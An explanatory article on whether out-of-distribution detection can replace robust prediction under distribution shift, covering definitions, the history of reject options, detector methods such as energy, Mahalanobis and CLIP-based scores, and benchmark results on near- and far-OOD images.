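# Can out-of-distribution detection substitute for robust prediction under distribution shift?

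## How does flagging an unfamiliar input differ from predicting correctly on it?

Out-of-distribution detection and robust prediction are two ways of handling inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign each new input one of a fixed set of labels. Statisticians treat the examples as random draws from a *training distribution*, which determines how often each combination of input and label occurs. A new input from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Detection flags an OOD input so that the system can *reject* it by withholding the model's prediction, whereas robust prediction means assigning it the correct label.

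Deployed models constantly receive OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions images from different machines and hospitals, lane boundaries in different cities, and speech in different accents. An ordinary classifier labels all of these, often with high confidence, and the label doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar.

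### Noisy cats and airplanes

Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs labels every input "cat" or "dog". A grainy photograph of a cat looks unlike its training data, but "cat" is still the right answer. This is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as P(x) ≠ P′(x) with P(y|x) = P′(y|x), where x is the image, y the label, P the training distribution and P′ the distribution in use.

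A photograph of an airplane, the example that Li and colleagues use, is a case of *semantic shift* because it belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. Formally, no label appears in both training and use. Researchers often divide semantic shift by how closely the input resembles the training data. For this classifier, a wolf would be *near-OOD* and an airplane *far-OOD*.

A good system labels the noisy cat "cat". Rejecting the image may be prudent if the model would otherwise label it "dog", but this leaves the user without an answer when a correct one exists. For the airplane, rejection is the best available outcome, because even a better classifier could only label it "cat" or "dog". Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Expecting The Unexpected* that robustness is usually preferable because the system keeps working, but that it is unattainable when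 no known label is correct.

Real inputs do not always fit clearly into either a new class or a known one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle". It might have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat, formally a new class, looks like an unusual member of a known one. Label sets also overlap unintentionally. An earlier collection of supposedly new classes contained "pastry dough", although the training classes already included "dough".

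Some inputs involve only known classes but still have no single right label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a dog next to a cat, and a more worrying one in which a system looking for dangerous objects is shown a knife and a hat together and reports the hat. Degradation can have a similar effect, because if the noisy photograph is bad enough, nobody can tell what animal is in it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task, with no universally agreed point at which a model should stop answering. Predicting robustly under covariate shift and rejecting inputs under semantic shift is therefore a good first rule, but it needs an exception for covariate-shifted inputs that no longer contain enough information.

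### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

Much confusion in this literature comes from conflating three tasks. *Shift detection* means determining whether an input came from a distribution other than the training distribution. *Error detection* means determining whether the model's prediction on the input is wrong. *Robust prediction* means predicting the correct label. A narrower and very common version of shift detection, new-class detection, ignores covariate shift and detects only semantic shift.

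The cat-and-dog classifier shows how far the tasks diverge. The table gives the ideal result for each.

| Input and model's label | Detecting any shift | Detecting new classes | Detecting errors | Predicting correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, "cat" | accept | accept | accept | "cat" |
| Clear cat, "dog" | accept | accept | reject | "cat" |
| Noisy cat, "cat" | reject | accept | accept | "cat" |
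| Noisy cat, "dog" | reject | accept | reject | "cat" |
| Airplane, either label | reject | reject | reject | no correct label |

All three kinds of detection accept the clear cat that the model labels correctly and reject the airplane, but they disagree on the noisy cat. An error detector should reject it only if this particular model mislabels it, while the right decision for a shift detector doesn't depend on the model's answer.

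Researchers have not settled what the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" should refer to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who call the task "notoriously ill-defined", contrast the classical aim of finding new classes with a more recent aim called failure detection. Under failure detection, an image counts as in-distribution (ID) if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD otherwise, wherever it came from. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts this aim, so its system should accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes and abstain on everything else. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) finds three conventions for covariate-shifted inputs in earlier work. Some researchers count them all as ID, some count them all as OOD, and some divide them case by case, for instance by whether the model classifies them correctly. The same detector can therefore score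 well under one convention and poorly under another.

### Measuring detection and measuring answers

A *detector* computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the score runs from 0 for unfamiliar to 1 for familiar and the threshold is 0.7, the detector accepts a clear image of a cat scoring 0.95 and flags an image of an airplane scoring 0.4. Raising the threshold flags more airplanes but also more cats, so performance at any single threshold only partly measures how good the score is.

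The usual way to avoid relying on a single threshold is to report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Suppose higher scores mean more familiar, and three clear photographs of cats and dogs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while two airplanes score 0.7 and 0.3. The airplane has the lower score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

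*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN and reported that it reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Neither number accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is an airplane, a detector set to accept 95% of ID inputs rejects about 50 cats and dogs for the one airplane it might catch. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) warns that the AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and also reports a measure that adjusts for this.

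The AUROC and FPR95 for shift detection do not involve the classifier's labels, but two measures of a *selective classifier* do. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function that determines, for each input, whether the classifier answers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A system that is given 1,000 photographs, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. If a stricter threshold leaves 600 answers with 12 errors, coverage drops to 60% and selective risk to 2%.

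Selective risk on its own can mislead, because a system can make it very low by answering almost nothing. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two formulations that prevent this. A designer can set a maximum risk and then maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and then minimise risk.

The choice of measure matters, as a hypothetical batch of 1,000 photographs shows. Suppose 900 are clear cats and dogs, on which the classifier makes 45 errors, and 100 are airplanes, on which it is always wrong. Without a detector, 145 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. A perfect shift detector, with an AUROC of 1, removes the airplanes and leaves 45 errors in 900 answers, a selective risk of 5%. This is a large improvement on the original 14.5%, and the detector discards no correct answers.

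If we replace the airplanes with 100 noisy photographs of cats, of which the classifier gets 80 right, then without a detector 65 of 1,000 answers are wrong, or 6.5%. The perfect shift detector still has an AUROC of 1 and still brings selective risk down to 5%, but it discards 80 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. A more robust classifier that gets 95 of the noisy photographs right would make 50 errors in 1,000 answers, which is also 5%, but at full coverage. The two solutions have the same selective risk, but the detector leaves 100 photographs for somebody else to handle.

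### Where the two goals came from

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than the study of distribution shift. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation proposed it in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on business documents (his paper is reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). Chow gave the machine one channel for each character and a rejection channel for ambiguous signals, and assigned separate losses to misreading, rejecting and reading correctly.

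The optimal rule is to answer or reject, whichever has the lower expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a rejection and 10 for a misreading. If the most probable character has probability p given the signal, the expected penalty is 10(1 − p) for answering and 1 for rejecting, so the machine should answer only when p is at least 0.9. In general, with penalties m for misreading, r for rejecting and c for a correct reading, the threshold is (m − r)/(m − c). Chow also proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still presents this rule as the optimal rejector and calls it Chow's rule.

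The proof requires the true probabilities, though, and Chow noted that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to obtain. It also assumes that every signal comes from one of the known characters, whose prior probabilities add up to one. The theory therefore covers a smudged 4 that might be a 9, but it gives no probability to an input that is none of the known characters, such as a coffee stain.

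In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and label, from *novelty rejection*, where the input is too unlike the training examples. More data does not necessarily resolve ambiguity, because the available measurements may not separate two classes no matter how many examples are collected. They also observe that a rejector that only filters inputs before they reach the model, without access to its predictions, typically handles only novelty, because it has no information about where the model errs.

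Distribution shift became a named safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on machine learning accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap. They wanted a model on a new distribution to often perform well, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. They treated these as two parts of a single goal and did not propose trading one for the other.

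The same agenda contains an early version of the argument that detection is more achievable than robust prediction. Even if inputs look completely different from the training data and accurate prediction is hopeless, it may still be possible to estimate the error rate, since the estimate only has to be large. The agenda also describes a difficulty with robustness under covariate shift, which assumes that the rule P(y|x) has not changed. This assumption is strong, and nobody can test it without the correct labels for the new inputs, which are usually missing.

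Hendrycks and Gimpel turned detection into a standard experimental task later that year. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their baseline scores each input by the classifier's highest class probability, and they tested it separately on detecting errors and detecting shifted inputs. On a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.93, and ordinary test images from photographs of scenes with 0.95. It performed much worse when the shifted inputs were more similar to the original data. With a model that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, it distinguished words in weblogs from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of only 0.61.

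People probably found it easier to treat the two tasks as one because a single score did well at both. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a speech model whose error rate rose only from 29.69% to 30.43% when they added background noise, while a separate detector identified the noisy recordings almost perfectly.

Since then, detection and robustness research have mostly gone separate ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most detection work concerns semantic shift, while researchers more commonly use covariate shift to test robustness. This division is sensible, but it means that a high score on a detection benchmark is usually weak evidence that a model can correctly classify a noisy image of a cat. The survey allows for exceptions in some medical or privacy-sensitive applications, where a designer may want the model to answer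 only on inputs exactly like the training data and reject any that have shifted.

### What "substitute" could mean

Even a perfect detector cannot replace robust prediction in tasks where people need answers on shifted inputs, because rejecting an input leaves it unanswered. Detection could still be enough if the only goal were safety, provided that rejection removed the harmful errors and the lost coverage were tolerable.

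Detection may be able to substitute for robust prediction under some kinds of shift. Semantic shift seems the easiest case, though detection is not quite a substitute there because robust prediction was never possible. The dispute is about covariate shift, where a correct label exists and the model may or may not find it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that flagging an input may be easier than predicting its label correctly, and that many detectors can be added to a trained model without affecting its accuracy on ID inputs. Li and colleagues, who call generalisation and detection "fundamentally different goals", argue that many applications need a model that copes with noisy images or a new hospital's scans, which implies that a flag is often not what the user wants.

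They also dispute that flagging is easy for the usual detectors, which rely on the classifier itself. Training a classifier only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what separates either from an airplane. Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar may therefore depend on information that training never supplied, so this yes-or-no question isn't necessarily easier than one with many possible answers.

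On the third reading, detection can substitute for robust prediction only where a safe fallback exists. A rejected X-ray can go to a radiologist, which takes up the radiologist's time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that asking a human may not be an option in time-critical situations. A moving car, for example, still has to be steered after its detector rejects a camera image.

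## How do detectors decide that an input is unfamiliar?

Most detectors compute their score from a neural network already trained as a classifier. The network's layers first turn an image into a long list of numbers called *features*, written h. A final layer then computes one number per class, called a *logit*, as z = Wh + b, where W and b are weights learned in training. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing exp(zᵢ) for each class i by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. A detector can use the features, the logits or the probabilities, or it can rely on a separate model. Researchers call a method *post-hoc* if it leaves the trained network unchanged.

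### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. It rests on the assumption that a classifier spreads its probability more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. They did not treat this probability as a reliable measure of confidence. Softmax uses exponentials, so a small increase in one logit can shift a lot of probability, and their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still be useful for detection, which only requires unfamiliar inputs to score lower than familiar ones. ODIN uses the same score but first rescales the logits and slightly alters the image in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

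Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the *energy score* as a replacement. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Large logits make the energy very negative, and the detector accepts an input if its energy is low enough.

A classifier with the classes cat, dog and rabbit might output the logits (5, 1, 0) for an input. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The top probability is therefore 148.4/152.1 = 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1 = −5.02. The table adds two more inputs.

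| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.506 | −2.68 |
| (12, 11.5, 11) | 0.506 | −12.68 |

Suppose a softmax detector accepts inputs with a top probability of at least 0.9, and an energy detector accepts inputs with an energy of −4 or lower. Both accept the first input. The other two inputs have the same top probability, which is below 0.9, so the softmax detector rejects both. The energy detector rejects (2, 1.5, 1) but accepts (12, 11.5, 11) and rates it as the most familiar of the three.

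This happens because the last vector is the middle one with 10 added to every logit, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Liu and colleagues show that the log of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. That is −2.68 + 2 = −0.68 for the middle vector and −12.68 + 12 = −0.68 for the last.

The right detector depends on the task. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might produce large logits for both "cat" and "dog". A detector of new classes should accept it, but an error detector could reasonably reject it. Liu and colleagues report that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies of the two images, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to separate.

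Liu and colleagues justify the score by treating exp(−E(x)), suitably normalised, as a probability density over inputs, and they argue that training lowers the energy of the training data. This argument seems weaker than the practical case for the score. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so, like that probability, it doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. If "cat" is the correct label, (2, 1.5, 1) and (12, 11.5, 11) incur the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't require familiar inputs to get larger logits, although they tend to.

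A more recent post-hoc method uses the curvature of the energy function instead of its value. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its weights change, and found sharper curvature for unfamiliar inputs, especially far-OOD ones. Computing this for every weight takes a lot of computation, so their detector, FOLD, computes how sharply log Σ exp(zᵢ) curves as the features change. The total curvature over the logits alone is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of class i. This is 0.05 for (5, 1, 0) and 0.61 for both other vectors, so alone it would rank the three vectors the same way as the softmax detector. FOLD uses W to convert the curvature from logits to features and partly rescales the features by their length, which increases the separation.

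### Distances between features

The final layer only has to separate the known classes, so its outputs may lose other information about the input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured unfamiliarity as a distance between features. Their method first runs the labelled training data through the network and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. It also computes one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, that describes how features spread around their class means. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a new input to class c, in the squared form these detectors use, is

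d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector takes the smallest of these distances and rejects the input if it is too large.

The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose there are only two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the class mean by 2 in the first feature gets a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

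The score is based on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues supported this assumption by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. The converse does not hold, because features that are not Gaussian can also lead to a softmax classifier.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both assumptions and found that they fail badly for some networks. In one image classifier, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than Gaussian distributions would allow. This network scored 0.26 on a measure of how far the classes' variances deviate from the shared one, compared with 0.05 for a network on which the Mahalanobis distance works well. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain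 black images often produce short vectors, so they could pass as familiar. Müller and Hein therefore divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances, which reduced the deviation to 0.12.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is an earlier modification of the Mahalanobis distance, meant for near-OOD inputs. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. The result is closer to a measure of whether the input resembles a particular class more than it resembles the training data in general.

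Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption altogether. They store the feature vector of every training image, scaled to length one. For a new input they scale its features the same way, compute the distance to each stored vector, sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the score:

r_k(x) = ‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎‖

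Here h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. A larger k makes the score less dependent on a single odd training image. The remaining assumption is that unfamiliar inputs have features where training examples are sparse. The method has to store all the vectors, but it needs no class labels. Sun and colleagues point out that modern search software can find approximate neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

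If a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, no distance measure on those features can separate them. A cat-and-dog classifier might do this with a wolf and a dog.

### Combining features and logits

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines information from features and logits because either alone is incomplete. A score based only on logits cannot detect changes in the features that leave every logit unchanged. The feature score that *ViM* starts from doesn't take into account which class the input resembles.

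Their method finds the directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal subspace, and splits each new feature vector into a part inside this subspace and a *residual* r outside it. A large residual means that the features combine in a way that is rare in the training data. The method multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to get a "virtual logit" z₀ = α‖r‖, and treats z₀ as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The constant is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts z₀ on the same scale as the real logits. The score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

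ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ))

The residual can change how familiar an input looks, even one that the energy detector accepted, such as the input with logits (12, 11.5, 11). If its virtual logit is 5, the ViM score is below 0.001 and the input still looks familiar, but if the virtual logit is 13, the score is 0.58. Wang and colleagues note that ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by z₀ + E(x), so ViM is the energy score with a penalty for a large residual. The penalty is useful only if familiar features lie close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

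### Likelihood under a generative model

A detector can also estimate how probable the input itself is, without using a classifier. A *generative model* learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, which need no labels, and the detector rejects inputs for which log p(x) is low. This method assumes that the model assigns a higher density to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that three kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

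*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explains such failures, at least for one kind of model, by the influence of background statistics. The remedy is to train a second model p₀ that captures only the background, and to score the difference:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Suppose a photograph of an airplane in a plain sky has log p = −100 and log p₀ = −98, while one of a cat has −130 and −150. The plain likelihood ranks the airplane as more familiar. The log ratio, log p − log p₀, is −2 for the airplane and 20 for the cat, so it ranks the cat as more familiar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, does not treat the problem as fully solved, because someone still has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

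Li and colleagues give a more general reason why p(x) alone is not enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its density under the OOD source to its density under the training distribution. A generative model of the training data estimates only the training density, and the background model can be seen as a guess at the OOD density.

### Comparing an image with class names

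Vision-language models such as CLIP let a detector use the names of classes. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. One part of it turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training makes the two vectors similar when an image and a text belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar one.

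An early detector of this kind, MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities with the known class names and uses the top probability. These probabilities have to add up to one even if no name fits. For this reason, many newer methods add names from outside the known classes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, build on a widely used version called NegLabel, whose score is

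S(x) = K(x) / (K(x) + U(x))

K(x) is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the known names, where s is the similarity between the image and a name, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter. U(x) is the same sum over the unknown names.

For example, suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog", the unknown names are "airplane" and "teapot", and τ = 0.01. A photograph of an airplane might have similarities of 0.18, 0.17, 0.29 and 0.16 to these four names, respectively. A softmax over only the known names gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. With all four names, the score S(x) is about 0.00002, so the detector rejects the image.

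The choice of unknown names matters. NegLabel searches a large dictionary for words whose text vectors are far from those of the known class names. Xu, Xu and colleagues point out that a word can be far from a class name and still be close to images of that class. In one of their examples, a picture of a triceratops matched the plant name "Amauropelta" better than it matched "triceratops". Their method, InterNeg, averages a sample of training images for each known class and keeps a word only if it is further from each average than that class's name is. During use, it also converts images it has confidently rejected into additional unknown "names".

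*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, MM-OOD, in which a language model that accepts images proposes the names. MM-OOD gives the model a typical picture of each known class and prompts it to name other classes that could be confused with that class. For far-OOD inputs, it prompts the model with an unrelated picture made by an image generator. Its score is the highest probability of any known name minus 0.25 times the highest probability of any proposed name.

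These methods change what "unfamiliar" means. CLIP's training data probably included many airplanes, but the airplane still counts as unfamiliar because it matches one of the unknown names. A noisy cat should still match "cat" best, as long as CLIP recognises it. The methods are therefore better suited to detecting new classes than to detecting shift in general. They also assume that CLIP can distinguish the classes and that at least one of the unknown names is close to the new input.

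### Training with example outliers

The remaining methods train the classifier itself to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed it example outliers during training. For a labelled training example (x, y) and an outlier x′, their loss is

L = −log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)]

averaged over many examples of each, where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so training pushes the top probability on outliers down towards 1/K. With three classes, an outlier with the logits (5, 1, 0) adds a penalty of 3.02 before multiplication by λ. The logits (2, 1.5, 1) add 1.18, close to the minimum of 1.10. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

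For image classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from large, varied collections of web images, after removing those that also appeared in the training set. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. The assumption is that what the classifier learns from these outliers carries over to different ones, which is more plausible for some outliers than for others. When they used noisy versions of images instead, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

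A penalty on probabilities cannot distinguish (2, 1.5, 1) from (12, 11.5, 11), so it doesn't directly control the energy. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a separate penalty for the energy score:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

Energy-based fine-tuning pushes the energy of training examples below a margin m_in and the energy of outliers above a higher margin m_out. With m_in = −10 and m_out = −4, an outlier with the logits (12, 11.5, 11) would incur a penalty of about 75, and one with (2, 1.5, 1) would incur none.

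*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at the optimum of this training, the energy depends only on the probability that an input came from the training set rather than the outlier set. The energy changes linearly from m_out to m_in as this probability rises from 0 to 1, so the detector is equivalent to a binary classifier that separates training data from outliers. An input that resembles neither can get almost any score, which is a problem because the detector is meant to handle unexpected inputs.

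A more obvious design adds a "none of these" class. The classifier has K + 1 outputs and is trained with the ordinary loss, with every outlier given the extra label. The detector's score is the probability of the extra class. This separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, whereas outlier exposure can confuse them because both can produce an even spread of probability over the known classes. The method still depends on which outliers are chosen for training, and Li and colleagues found it effective only when these were similar to the outliers encountered in use.

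### Requirements and choice of method

Every detector needs some ID inputs to set its threshold, usually so that it accepts 95% of them. Beyond that, the requirements differ.

| Method | What it needs besides a trained classifier |
|---|---|
| Top probability, energy | Nothing |
| FOLD | Nothing, or ID data for automatic tuning |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled training data |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored features of the training data |
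| ViM | Training data, without labels |
| Likelihood | Training data and a generative model; no classifier |
| Likelihood ratio | The same, plus a background model |
| Class names | A vision-language model and lists of names; no classifier |
| Outlier exposure, energy training, extra class | Labelled training data, example outliers and more training |

The table slightly understates what some methods require, because many have settings that someone must choose. Lee and colleagues criticised ODIN for tuning its settings on examples of the outliers it was going to detect, which are usually not available in advance. Their full method combines distances from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples, but they also showed that its settings could be tuned on training data alone. FOLD's automatic tuning uses artificial outliers instead of real ones, creating them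 by masking logits of ID inputs.

Which detector works best also depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) related the ranking of detectors to how tightly a network's features cluster around their class means and how well those means align with the final layer's weights. Scores that compare an input with class means or decision boundaries ranked higher when features were tight and well aligned, while scores based on gradients or on the subspace that the features occupy ranked higher when features were looser. Eight such measurements of a trained classifier were enough to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors without any OOD data for that classifier.

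## How many unfamiliar inputs do detectors catch, and why do they miss the rest?

Detectors catch almost all inputs from some new classes that look very different from the training data, but they often miss more than half of the unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble a known class. These results come from benchmarks that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how well a detector's score separates them. Most of the image benchmarks below take their familiar inputs from ImageNet-1k (ImageNet for short), a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

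### Choosing the unfamiliar images

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark for comparing detectors. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes its ImageNet version, which has two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far-OOD sets, iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. Xu and colleagues, who developed InterNeg, say that OpenOOD divides near from far by how well detectors perform on each set, so near-OOD images are harder partly by definition.

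It is hard to ensure that a benchmark's unfamiliar images really are unfamiliar. A street photograph may contain a traffic light, which is an ImageNet class, but the benchmark still counts it as a mistake if a detector accepts the photograph. The NINCO paper took 400 images from each of eleven earlier test sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. Only 153 of the 400 images from Places, a set of scenes, were left.

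Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much this matters by running 21 post-hoc detectors on a large classifier, EVA02-L, and taking the best result on each set. These best results averaged an FPR95 of 22.6% on the eleven full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. Much of the apparent error on the older sets therefore seems to come from images that the detector was right to accept. NINCO has 5,879 images, and ImageNet-OOD, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built from a larger version of ImageNet, has 31,802. Their creators inspected every image.

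All of these sets test semantic shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD to cover other shifts as well. Besides new classes, it includes:

- adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier fail
- synthetic images of ImageNet classes from two image generators
- ImageNet photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or added brightness
- 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known classes

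The photographs with two known classes come from another collection, so a detector might flag them for some difference unrelated to the second object. To check this, Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a similar set with only one known class per photograph. Detectors performed close to chance on it, which suggests that they flag the two-class photographs mainly because of the second object.

Other benchmarks use medical or industrial images instead of everyday photographs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, used OpenMIBOOD, which covers tissue slides, endoscopic video and brain scans, and ICONIC-444, which covers industrial images of almonds, wheat and other products.

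### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

The table shows the FPR95 on several test sets, where lower is better. ResNet-50 is an older image classifier with about 26 million parameters, and EVA02-L has about 305 million. For both, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best result from 21 detectors on each set. InterNeg uses CLIP without further training on ImageNet. The two papers use slightly different versions of the test sets.

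| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, best detector | InterNeg | EVA02-L, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 31.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 32.3% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 60.9% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 70.0% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | not reported | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | not reported | 65.0% |

InterNeg misses 0.4% of the plant images but 61% of the NINCO images. Older detectors show a similar pattern. On ResNet-50, the top-probability baseline from 2016 has an average FPR95 of 51% on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets and 66% on its near-OOD sets, according to Yahiaoui and colleagues. SCALE, a later detector that rescales the network's internal activations, averages 17% and 60%, so most of the improvement on this network has been on far-OOD images.

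The classifier seems to matter more than the detector for near-OOD images. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L reduces the best FPR95 on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 21 detectors, and a designer wouldn't have the test results needed to choose it in advance. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so its 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD may partly reflect having seen the "new" classes before.

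### New classes inside ImageNet itself

Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set in the table. Its images come from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs used to test classifiers. An earlier project re-examined them all and left 2,597 without any ImageNet label. Two annotators checked each of these 2,597 using reverse image search, a language model's description and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes. A third joined when they disagreed.

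The annotators confirmed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, and they could name it. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". More than half of the 655 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or species. Another 962 images did contain an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. Even careful people with good tools often struggle to tell whether an image belongs to a known class.

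Every combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR95 of at least 51%. The best classifier trained on ImageNet labels had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Vision-language models did better when the detector also had a list of unknown class names. With names from a general dictionary, the average FPR95 over eight models was 74.6%. They then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which reduced the average to 58.6%. Collecting many more relatives did not reduce it further.

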